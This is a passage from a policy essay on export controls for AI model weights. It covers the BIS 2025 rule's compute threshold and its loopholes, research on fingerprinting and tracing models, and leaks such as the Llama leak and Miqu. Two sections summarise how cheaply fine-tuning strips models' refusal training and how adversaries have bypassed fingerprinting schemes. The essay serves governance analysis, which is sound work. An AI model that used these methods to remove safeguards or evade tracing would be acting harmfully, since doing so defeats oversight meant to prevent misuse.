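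The difference in scale supports them. Snuffle's source code fills fewer than four printed pages. The weights of Kimi K3 would fill nearly two million 500-page books, if each weight were printed as one character and each page held 3,000 characters. Nobody would learn anything by reading those books.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, takes the opposite view. It argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same free-speech concerns as the encryption controls did, because software also conveys ideas and technical knowledge. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) advised the Commerce Department that it might have to tailor any rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

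The scientific use of weights is a better argument for protection than their readability. A researcher who claims to have removed a dangerous behaviour by editing a model's weights may have to share the edited file so that others can check the claim. The Ninth Circuit gave a similar reason for protecting Snuffle, noting that other cryptographers could compile source code and test it. Rozenshtein answers that weights are mainly used to run models, whatever their scientific value. That is true of most downloads, but the dissenting judge in Bernstein made much the same argument about encryption code and was outvoted.

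Legal scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what models produce. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), TechFreedom argues for protecting AI outputs because the government could otherwise dictate what a chatbot may or must say. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that a model has no intentions, so its outputs are not speech and users have no free-speech right to receive them.

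If people have a right to use AI models, a ban on weights may indirectly violate it whenever they need the file to use the model. Rozenshtein accepts this, comparing such a ban to one on a video game, whose object code is not itself protected speech. But he points out that most people use models through the cloud and never need the weights. Trevino and Nikolich also separate users' rights from the status of the weights, so the law could protect a right to a model's answers without protecting the file that produces them.

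Rozenshtein has the better argument about ordinary distribution, because a recipient can learn little from a weights file until a computer runs it. But the Bernstein court did not rule on object code, which is the closest thing to weights in these cases. A government that banned publication would have to expect a long court fight with an uncertain result.

### How far the analogy holds

Weights spread as easily as encryption software but are much harder to make. A competent programmer can write an encryption program from a published description, as Zimmermann did with PGP, but nobody can reproduce a frontier model's weights from a paper without the data and a training run. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will exceed a billion dollars for the largest models by 2027.

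There are therefore few frontier developers, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski, all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States or China. Large companies with offices and bank accounts are also more likely to obey an export rule than the scattered volunteers of the 1990s were. However, Washington has little power over Chinese developers.

A given model also gets easier to make over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in a little over two years. This progress also erodes the value of a stolen frontier model, which is outdated a year later. By contrast, a well-designed encryption program can stay secure for decades, so one escaped copy did lasting damage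 to the encryption controls.

Hardware is the other large difference. PGP ran on ordinary home computers, which no government could have restricted, whereas a frontier model needs scarce AI chips. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore not evidence against chip controls, which had no equivalent in that dispute. But this difference disappears for small models, which makes their comparison with PGP close. Gomes notes that people can run compressed open-weight models on consumer hardware, and that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

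The history of encryption controls therefore leaves open the possibility that weight controls could work. The encryption controls held for decades where a limited number of companies sold finished products, and even fewer companies make closed frontier models. The precedent is much less encouraging for a ban on open weights. American companies turned against the encryption rules when foreign rivals could sell products that they could not export, and Chinese developers already give away models close to the frontier. If the United States alone banned publication, its developers would lose users to those models, and foreign buyers with enough chips could still run them.

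## How the 2025 US rule defined controlled weights

The January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, avoided the encryption dispute by controlling only unpublished weights. It contains the only general definition of a sensitive AI model that US export rules have had. Anyone drafting a new control on weights would also have to decide what to measure.

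BIS did not offer the weight control as a replacement for chip controls, and the same rule extended chip licensing to the whole world. BIS argued that a hostile government could not use an advanced model without the weights, and could not train its own without thousands of advanced chips. The second half of that argument assumes that chip controls work. BIS also expected foreign developers to keep producing stronger models, which would make controls on anything behind the frontier ineffective. By BIS's reasoning, a weight control delays the spread of the newest models but does little to stop the spread of older ones.

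### The threshold and the exclusions

ECCN 4E091 covers the weights of any AI model that took 10^26 or more operations to train. BIS approximates the number of operations as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of training data. For each piece of data, the model uses about two operations per weight to produce an output and four to work out the corrections. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counts towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data does not.

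BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Government experts expected the next generation of models, at about 10^26, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS stated that it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) reports that BIS believed no current model of any kind met it. This is consistent with Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), which puts the threshold at roughly double the compute of the most advanced models at the time.

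Published weights fall outside the entry, however much compute went into them. BIS does not usually control published technology, and it gave further reasons for excluding published weights. The best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because closed developers had better, secret methods. Open weights also let small research groups study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies build products such as translation software. BIS judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching.

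BIS also excluded closed models that were no better than what anyone could download, on the grounds that nobody would have a reason to steal them. To apply this exclusion, an exporter needs a number that can be called the floor. It is the number of operations needed, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best published one. Capability here means the result on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which BIS did not name. A closed model trained from scratch needs a licence only if

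training operations ≥ 10^26 and training operations ≥ floor

The floor is lower than the compute the best open model's developer used if that developer was wasteful, or if others have since published better methods. Once set, the floor does not fall when methods improve further, so an exporter can rely on it. The exporter could take the number from BIS guidance, or from technical opinions by the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. It could also ask BIS to classify the model.

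The remaining exclusion covers closed models built on published weights, such as a bank's private version of a Llama model, if the additional training takes no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the floor, whichever is higher. These figures are from the control-list entry, which is the text with legal force, and Perkins Coie gives the same ones. However, BIS's own preface to the rule gives 2 × 10^25, and WilmerHale gives 10^25 or 10 per cent.

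This allowance made no difference when BIS wrote it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest open models of the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Adding 2.5 × 10^25 brings the total to 6.3 × 10^25, which is still under the main threshold. The allowance matters only when somebody builds on an open model that took at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations to train.

### Running models through the test

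The table applies the test to four real models and a hypothetical one. Meta published the figures behind the Llama estimate (405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens). The Grok 3 figure is an outside estimate by Epoch AI. Elon Musk's company xAI released that model a month after the rule came out.

| Model | Training operations | Weights published? | Under ECCN 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
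| Closed model built on Llama 3.1 405B with 7 × 10^25 more operations (invented) | 1.08 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| Grok 3 at launch | About 4.6 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | No | Uncertain |
| Kimi K3 | Probably below 10^26 | Yes | No |

Grok 3 is the simplest case. It was trained with well over 10^26 operations, its weights were closed, and the floor did not exempt it because no known open model had used that much compute. If the rule had been in force, xAI would have needed a licence or an exception to put a copy in a foreign data centre. The definition probably covered no models in January 2025, but by February it would have covered a commercial product.

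The compute test can require a licence for a weaker model but not for a stronger one. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used to train GPT-5, but Epoch AI thinks it used less than for the model's predecessor, GPT-4.5, which is weaker on most tasks. If the threshold lies between the two, GPT-4.5 needs a licence and GPT-5 doesn't. The outcome could also depend on whether OpenAI trained GPT-5 on text generated by another of its models, because BIS has a special rule for such data.

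Kimi K3 is exempt because Moonshot AI published it, and its release could also affect which closed models are controlled. Since Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, Moonshot AI would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, roughly ten times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model by trial and error on problems, adds to the count, but the total was probably still below the threshold. If so, and if Moonshot AI has published its main methods, the minimum computation needed to match Kimi K3 is also below 10^26 operations, and the release exempts no closed models.

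The exclusion compares training operations, not abilities, so it can miss closed models that are less powerful than the best open one, which BIS said it wanted to spare. Suppose an American company has a closed model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train and is worse than Kimi K3. Nobody would steal it when Kimi K3 is free, yet it would still need a licence. An open model trained with fewer operations excludes fewer closed models from the licence requirement, however capable it is.

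A large and less efficient open release would have had the opposite effect. Suppose xAI had published Grok 3's weights on the day it launched the model, and nobody had yet published a way to match it with less compute. The floor would have risen to 4.6 × 10^26, and every closed model below that level would have been free of the control. The allowance for building on open weights would have grown to 1.15 × 10^26, more than the original threshold for a whole model. The release did not have to come from an American company, so a Chinese developer could have raised the US threshold by publishing the weights of such a model.

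Only an open model close to the frontier can do much to loosen the control. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. On the most natural reading of the rule, an open model that matched Grok 3 sixteen months after its launch would set a floor of 1.15 × 10^26. One that matched it after two years would set a floor of less than 6 × 10^25, which is below the main threshold and would not free any weights from control.

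It is unclear whether any release has done so. BIS suspended enforcement before exporters needed an official figure for the floor, and Kimi K3, the obvious candidate, probably doesn't qualify.

### Why training compute is a weak measure

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance, citing research that links more compute to better results for a fixed model design. But as designs improve, the same performance takes less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models with the abilities that led BIS to choose it. At the same eight-month halving rate, a developer could match a January 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.25 × 10^25 operations by January 2027.

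Developers can also get more capability out of each counted operation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to do this: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a smaller model, and using more compute at inference. ECCN 4E091 deals with some of them better than others.

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, which can make a model much better at a particular task. BIS includes it in the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one training run into two. But a closed model that took 9 × 10^25 operations might become far better at breaking into computers after one per cent more training. Its total would be 9.09 × 10^25, still below the threshold, so it would need no licence.

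Reuse means training a new model with the help of an old one, for instance on the old model's answers. Under the BIS rule, if more than ten per cent of a model's training operations use unpublished data generated by one other model, the exporter must add the operations used to generate that data to the new model's total. If the older model's weights are also closed, the exporter must add all the operations used to train it as well.

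Under this provision, whether a model needs a licence can depend on how much of its training uses another model's output. If a developer spends 2 × 10^25 operations training a small model, and 30 per cent of them go on answers written by a closed model as large as Grok 3, the large model's compute is added to the small one's. The total is then at least 4.8 × 10^26, and the small model needs a licence. If the share is nine per cent, the total stays at 2 × 10^25 and no licence is needed. If the large model is open, its training compute doesn't count, whatever the share. An outsider would find it very hard to check the share, because only the developer knows what went into the training data.

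Expansion adds layers or expert sub-networks to a small trained model, then continues training it. The result can be as good as a large model trained from scratch, with fewer operations. BIS's definition of operations seems to include the training of the original small model. But even when the developer counts every operation, the total is still lower than for training from scratch, so a model of a given ability can end up under the threshold.

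The largest gap is inference compute, because long reasoning and repeated attempts make a model more capable without adding to its training total. The main exception is when the developer trains a model on the resulting answers. The provision on generated data probably covers reinforcement learning, since the model produces its own training data, but BIS did not say so explicitly.

Training compute can also overstate a model's capability. A badly designed training run could use 10^26 operations and produce a mediocre model, and the developer would need a licence to export it.

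### Compute thresholds or capability tests

The usual defence of compute thresholds is that developers know in advance how much compute they will use to train a model. BIS observed that developers of advanced models set a compute budget before they begin training. By contrast, nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

This advantage matters less for exports than for rules on training, because there are no weights to export until training has finished. Knowing early still helps a company that must decide a year ahead whether to build a data centre in Brazil or Texas. It also helps a cloud company that rents out the chips, because it can estimate the compute from the number of chips and the length of the contract but normally has no right to test its customer's model.

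Compute is also easy to calculate and fairly hard to dispute. Test results depend heavily on how testers run the test. A model that succeeds at a break-in once in a hundred attempts will probably fail if the testers allow one attempt and succeed if they allow several hundred, so an exporter who wants to avoid a licence has an incentive to allow only one. The government could run the tests itself, but it would need staff, access to unreleased models and new tests whenever models became too capable for the old ones. Each update to a model might also require retesting.

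Capability tests have a decisive advantage over compute thresholds because they measure what the government is worried about. Testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws bears directly on cyberattacks, while a count of training operations doesn't show whether the model was trained on software or poetry. The case for controlling weights is strongest when the aim is to deny a rival particular dangerous capabilities, and for that aim compute alone is the wrong basis for refusing a licence.

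A better design would use compute to decide which developers must submit a model for testing, and the test results to decide whether the model needs a licence. A low threshold would then do little harm, since a model that exceeded it would be tested, not banned. BIS's rule already relied partly on test results, because calculating the floor requires comparing models on benchmarks. BIS also said it would consider better measures as they became available. Small models with dangerous specialised abilities would still escape testing, unless the threshold were so low that hundreds of developers had to submit models.

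### Who could receive controlled weights

The rule required a licence to send controlled weights to any country. BIS took this approach because a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model.

Whether BIS would grant the licence depended on a list of 19 places: the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The regulation set a presumption of denial for any recipient if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside these places. BIS's preface describes this policy inconsistently. One passage applies the presumption to every application, while another bases it on the country the weights are sent to. WilmerHale's summary also bases it on the destination.

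The difference would have mattered to multinational companies. Under the regulation, a Brazilian company's office in Germany faced a presumption of denial, but a German company's office in Brazil did not. A rule based on destination would have reversed both outcomes. The regulation is the binding text, and its approach makes more sense for weights because a company can copy a file from one office to another in minutes.

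An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) would have allowed many transfers without a licence application. It covered exports of controlled weights to companies from the 19 places, at sites anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, which include China. The recipient had to store the weights in a facility that met security standards, which Perkins Coie lists as baseline protection for chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity, and standards for personnel. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet these standards.

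Under the rule, OpenAI could have put its newest model in its own secure data centre in Brazil, and a German carmaker could have received a copy for its factory in Mexico. A Brazilian bank would have had to apply for a licence and would probably have been refused. It could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule placed no new restrictions on apps or APIs. This limits what the control could have achieved against a rival that wanted a model's answers. BIS defended this approach as a way to spread the benefits of AI while keeping the weights in safe places.

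The rule also waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to foreign staff who were permanent, regular employees of companies based in the 19 places. An American AI company could therefore let a Chinese citizen with a permanent job there work with the weights without a licence, but it might have needed one for a Chinese contractor or visiting researcher.

#### Models trained abroad

BIS extended the control to foreign models with a new foreign direct product rule, which treated weights as a product of the data centre where the model was trained. If a foreign developer trained a model using 10^26 or more operations on advanced chips subject to the EAR, the closed weights were also subject to the EAR, wherever they went next. Later fine-tuning on other hardware did not change this.

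Suppose a Chinese company had trained such a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The company would have needed a US licence to send the weights to Beijing, even if no American had worked on the model. BIS would have struggled to detect the transfer. The company could also have avoided the requirement legally by publishing the weights, which would have left the United States worse off than if they had gone only to Beijing.

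This part of the rule depended on the chip controls. BIS claimed authority over foreign weights based on the chips that produced them, and it identified those chips by their control-list entries, chiefly 3A090 and 4A090. If the United States abolished those entries, it would need another legal basis for controlling a model trained in Malaysia. The chip controls also depended on the definition of a controlled model, because companies that received chips under exception AIA had to promise not to rent them to outsiders for training models covered by ECCN 4E091.

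#### The warning to cloud companies

Renting chips inside the United States posed a different problem. For example, the Texas subsidiary of a Brazilian company could rent chips from an American cloud provider and use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model. The provider would hand over the finished weights in Texas, and they would leave the country only if the subsidiary sent them to its parent.

BIS added this situation to its list of "red flags", the warning signs that exporters must look into. The cloud provider should ask whether the customer plans to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the warning might have aided and abetted a violation. WilmerHale points out that this is a strict liability offence, so a company can commit it without intending to. The provider would therefore have had to find out who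 ultimately owned its customers and roughly how much compute each was using for training. The November 2026 rule now requires something similar of data centres abroad.

### From publication to repeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. BIS received 67 public comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), several prominent US technology companies publicly complained that the rule held back American business without addressing the security problem, while other AI companies supported it.

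The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). The entry for model weights stayed on the control list until 19 November 2026, when BIS deleted it along with the related foreign direct product rule and license exception AIA, according to Holland & Knight.

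BIS's stated reasons in May 2025 concerned the whole rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (Swanson, 2025) lists them as unnecessary burdens on industry, friction with countries relegated to "second-tier" status, and harm to American innovation. The complaint about second-tier countries could apply to weights, since Brazilian companies faced a presumption of denial for them, but the rule's country quotas were for chips. Holland & Knight's account of the November 2026 repeal gives no separate reason for dropping the weight control.

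BIS nevertheless treated the two halves differently. It replaced the worldwide chip licensing with narrower controls and a new one on remote access, but it did not replace the weight entry. It may have thought that companies would guard their best weights anyway, as it acknowledged in the 2025 rule that they did. It may also have seen less need for a general definition after restricting two of Anthropic's models by letter in June 2026. Both explanations are guesses. The repeal is poor evidence that controls on closed weights fail, because no company ever had to comply with this one.

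## Experiments on altering and tracing released weights

BIS never enforced its weight control, so there is no record of how well a government can track a controlled model once others have the weights. Researchers have tested parts of the problem in the laboratory by studying how cheaply someone can change a model and whether an investigator can still recognise it afterwards.

### How one model becomes many files

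Software often identifies a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so a list of forbidden hashes would catch only exact copies. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes several ways someone might alter a stolen model, including fine-tuning, compression and merging, all of which are also ordinary engineering practice.

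Fine-tuning changes the weights slightly. An engineer can instead leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside them.

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, as *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2025) explains. Going from 32 bits to 8 shrinks the file to a quarter of its size and changes nearly every number in it. Pruning compresses a model by removing the weights that matter least. Researchers have cut the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 down to 1.3 billion weights. An official who applied the 6 × N × D formula to the smaller model would get less than a fifth of the computation that went into the original.

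Merging combines several models into one. According to *Model Merging* (2026), engineers often just average the weights of models fine-tuned from the same base, and companies use this to produce their best models. A merged model has several parents, so a control list would need a threshold for how much of a controlled parent makes the result controlled.

The January 2025 rule dealt with derived models by counting the training operations behind them. Those operations appear in the developer's records but not in the model file, so an inspector who finds an unlabelled model can't count them.

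A government could instead describe a controlled model by its purpose. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes how BIS tried this in 2020 with software for finding objects in satellite images. The rule listed four features, including a graphical interface and a particular type of neural network. Someone later used open-source tools to adapt CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to analyse satellite images. Such a rule misses a general model that the recipient adapts after export.

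### Undoing safety training

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can reverse this. According to Gomes, Qi and colleagues did so in 2024 with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. He also cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to remove safeguards.

Fine-tuning a larger model takes more computation, but not much more. Training Kimi K3 on a million tokens, far more than a few dozen examples contain, would take about 6 × 10^17 operations. The 24 H100s that can hold the model would need just over four minutes at a tenth of their peak speed, although they might only have enough memory to train an adapter. Chip controls therefore can't prevent this kind of alteration. A government that licenses the export of weights should assume that a hostile recipient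 will remove the model's safeguards.

Gomes argues instead that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place, because Qi and colleagues also succeeded with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune online. He is right that closed models share the weakness, but a company that offers fine-tuning online can screen the training examples, test the resulting model and shut it down, which nobody can do to a model on someone else's computer.

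### Reading a fingerprint from the weights

A model's fingerprint is a feature that it shares with its altered copies but not with models that others trained separately. Some methods search for it in the weights, because traces of the random starting values survive there even after long fine-tuning.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models were trained separately by comparing the order of their hidden units, the thousands of small calculations inside each layer. If the models were trained separately, the twelfth unit in one doesn't especially resemble the twelfth unit in the other. Fine-tuning changes the units slightly but leaves them in place. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the original order.

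The Stanford researchers compared all 210 pairs among 21 public models that share the architecture of Llama 7B, and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, which had received 750 billion tokens of further training, over a third of what Llama 2 received. The odds of such a close match arising by chance were below one in 10^300. The test also linked the leaked model Miqu-70B to Llama 2, and it did not link two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starts.

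Shuffling a model's units defeats this test without changing the model's answers. The researchers therefore built a second test, which compares two sets of weights that have to be shuffled together. It also found every related pair of models, and it still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, but it doesn't give exact odds.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, use quantities that such disguises don't affect. Two tables of weights in each layer, W_Q and W_K, together determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. Someone could multiply W_Q by an invertible matrix C and make an opposite change to W_K. Both tables would look different, but their product would stay the same:

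(W_Q C)(W_K C^−T)^T = W_Q C C^−1 W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T

SELF calculates a fingerprint from products of this kind in the first eight layers, then measures the distance between two models' fingerprints. A distance below 24 counts as a match. The table gives some distances from Llama 2 7B.

| Model | Distance from Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|
| Copy compressed to 4 bits | 0.016 |
| Chat version | 0.82 |
| CodeLlama (500 billion more training tokens) | 12.7 |
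| Copy cut to 1.3 billion weights, without retraining | 23.3 |
| Ten unrelated models | Above 34 |

Compression to fewer bits hardly changes the fingerprint, but the heavily pruned copy barely counts as a match. The researchers chose the limit of 24 partly from results like these, so the method may make more mistakes with new models.

To use either method, an investigator needs the weights of the model under investigation. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but the operator of a private model would have to hand them over. Both methods also detect only inherited weights. Zhu and colleagues count a model distilled from another model's answers as independent, so their test could not settle whether Moonshot AI distilled Claude Fable 5.

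### Fingerprints in a model's answers

An investigator who can only query a suspect model has to infer its origin from its answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for mistakes that two models share. Two models may give the same answer simply because it is correct, but the same unusual wrong answer suggests a common origin.

The Oxford researchers start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and select 40 that the original model gets wrong consistently and confidently, and that an unrelated model rarely gets wrong in the same way. They then test the suspect model on those 40. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model did so on only 10.

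The full test covered 770 pairs from 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. At a setting that wrongly flagged one per cent of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8 per cent of the related pairs. Four earlier methods found between 7 and 19 per cent.

Two of those methods had done much better in their developers' own tests. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports finding 80 to 90 per cent of derived models in a collection of over 600. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports 88 to 97 per cent after further training or quantisation. The format of the questions explains part of the difference. Many of the Oxford pairs matched a raw model, which continues a text, with a chat model, which expects a conversation. When the Oxford researchers used the raw format throughout, the best rival method found 82 per cent and Stemma 90 per cent. Detection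 rates therefore depend on conditions that the operator of a suspect model can change.

A one per cent false alarm rate is also high for a broad search. Suppose a regulator tests two million public models, roughly the number on Hugging Face, and 1,000 of them derive from a controlled model. At Stemma's rates, the regulator would find 878 of those and wrongly flag about 20,000 others. Reading the weights would work better for public files. Questioning models makes more sense when the regulator already suspects a particular online service.

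#### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also plant a fingerprint before it releases a model. Older methods train the model to give a fixed, odd reply to a secret question. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues instead train the model to favour certain words when it answers questions in French. At each step, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model chooses green ones slightly more often than it otherwise would.

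If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and a share g of the n tokens in the model's answers is green, the strength of the evidence is roughly

z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ) / n)

A z-score above 4 would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests. Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and fine-tuning has weakened the fingerprint until only 51 per cent of the tokens in the model's answers are green. One answer of 200 tokens gives a z-score of about 0.3, which could easily be chance, but pooling a thousand such answers gives a z-score of almost 9.

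The ETH Zurich researchers asked each suspect model 1,000 questions, which they estimate would cost about 20 cents at GPT-5's prices. In tests on three models with 1 to 8 billion weights, they detected the fingerprint every time after fine-tuning, compression to 8 or 4 bits, or pruning that removed half the weights. Two older planted fingerprints mostly disappeared after fine-tuning.

#### Operators who try to hide

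Someone who deliberately breaks an export control will probably try to disguise the model. The Oxford researchers assume that the operator doesn't detect their questions or alter the replies. The ETH fingerprint survived several deliberate attempts to remove it, but an operator who knew that the secret subject was French could avoid detection by refusing to answer in French.

Merging a fingerprinted model with a clean one can also weaken the fingerprint. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that less of a Llama 2 model's fingerprint survived as the clean model's share of the merge grew. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues designed attacks for specific weaknesses and completely bypassed ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes, while the models remained useful. High survival rates after ordinary fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence that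 a fingerprint would survive a determined smuggler's attempts to defeat it.

### What a regulator could do with a match

Suppose a developer has lawfully sent a closed model to ten foreign customers, and a very similar model appears on a server in Hong Kong. A fingerprint match could show that the server is running a copy. If the developer had put a different fingerprint in each customer's copy, the match might also show whose copy had leaked. The government could then fine that customer, refuse it further exports and impose sanctions on the server's operator.

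A fingerprint could not get the weights back. Even if a court orders a company to delete a file, every other copy still works, whereas a smuggler whose chips are seized by customs officers has fewer chips. Fingerprints can therefore deter customers who fear losing future business, but they offer little protection against a spy agency that already has the model.

A match also isn't proof of wrongdoing. If the original is an open-weight model, US export rules let anyone send it anywhere. Even for a closed model, Zhang, Safronov and Martin advise against taking enforcement action based on their method alone, and want investigators to consider licences and development records too. Zhang, Xu and Zheng found that an accuser could manipulate an older method to make unrelated models look related. A Chinese company accused by the US government could raise that possibility, especially if the American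 developer had produced the fingerprint. For a closed model, outsiders would usually have to rely on the developer, because Stemma needs the original model's internal scores for each possible answer.

### Weights that resist modification

Nobody can recall copies of released weights, so some researchers have tried to make them less useful to people who want to misuse them. Henderson and colleagues developed a "self-destructing model", which works normally on permitted tasks but is such a poor starting point for a forbidden one that an attacker would do about as well by training a new model. The training program repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model for the forbidden task, then adjusts the original weights so that the fine-tuning works less well.

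The experiment involved a small BERT-type language model, a kind mainly used to classify text. The forbidden task was identifying a person's gender, and the permitted one was identifying their profession. The method largely prevented the model from identifying gender without making it worse at identifying professions. Simpler training against the forbidden task did little to make the attacker's work harder.

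The experiment blocked one narrow task that the researchers had chosen in advance, which is far from making a frontier model that nobody can turn into a hacking tool. Hacking draws on much the same skills as ordinary programming, so blocking it would probably make the model worse at programming. An attacker may also use methods that the program did not imitate during training.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists modification-resistant models among its unsolved problems. According to Gomes, the UK AI Security Institute concluded in 2025 that existing protections against tampering were still insufficient.

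Even a large improvement in defences might not matter much to a state. Making Qi and colleagues' attack a thousand times as expensive would raise its cost to 200 dollars, and making it a million times as expensive would raise it to 200,000 dollars, still a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. The attacker also has to succeed only once, because anyone can copy the altered file. Resistant weights would mainly stop amateurs, and only until someone more skilled published an altered version.

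Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better, since an attacker would then have to supply it. That could help with some biological knowledge, but not with skills such as programming that the model needs for legitimate work.

### Copies on private machines

The experiments measure how often a test recognises a model that someone has already decided to examine. The share of illegal copies that a government would find is

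share found = share examined × detection rate

If investigators examine 5 per cent of the copies and recognise 88 per cent of those, they find 4.4 per cent of the total. A perfect test would raise this only to 5 per cent.

Laboratory experiments can't measure what share of copies investigators will get to examine, because that depends on whether governments pay people to search, whether companies report what they see, and whether foreign authorities help. Someone who runs a model privately has no reason to answer an investigator's questions or hand over the file. Gomes points out that cloud companies can't monitor compressed models running on home computers.

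Very large models are a little easier to look for. Kimi K3 needs at least 24 H100s, so many users would have to rent the chips, and a government could require cloud companies to check for controlled models. The United States could probably impose that requirement on foreign data centres only through its authority over the chips inside them, which the November 2026 rule uses to make the data centres check their customers. If the United States gave up its chip controls, it would lose its best means of finding illegal copies of the largest models.

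## Recorded leaks, thefts and imitation of models

In the two best-known leaks of model weights, the leaker seems to have had the developer's permission to hold the file. In February 2023 Meta announced Llama, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered it to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but users were already passing the files directly between their computers. That July Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to use.

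An export control would probably not have prevented the leak. Many of the approved researchers worked in the United States, and one American can pass a file to another without exporting anything. The January 2025 rule would also not have covered Llama, because its largest version took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train, less than one per cent of the threshold.

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model built on Llama 2. He blamed the leak on an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Mistral had watermarked the copy, which could help show where it came from.

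Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had turned a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. They didn't need a leak, because Meta had published the weights. They fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence forbids military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop it. The 2025 US export rule would not have stopped it either, because it exempted published weights.

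### Thefts that reached the courts

As of December 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. One could still have happened, because a thief can copy the file without altering the original, so, as SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024, the owner may never notice.

The known criminal cases concern secrets other than model weights. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). He had meanwhile founded an AI company in China. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Prosecutors have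 also charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

Know-how of this kind is harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that it is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give some of it away. Someone who steals training methods can build new models if they have the chips, whereas stolen weights provide a finished model to run. Chip controls therefore reduce the value of stolen know-how, but controls on weights don't cover it.

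### What it takes to guard weights

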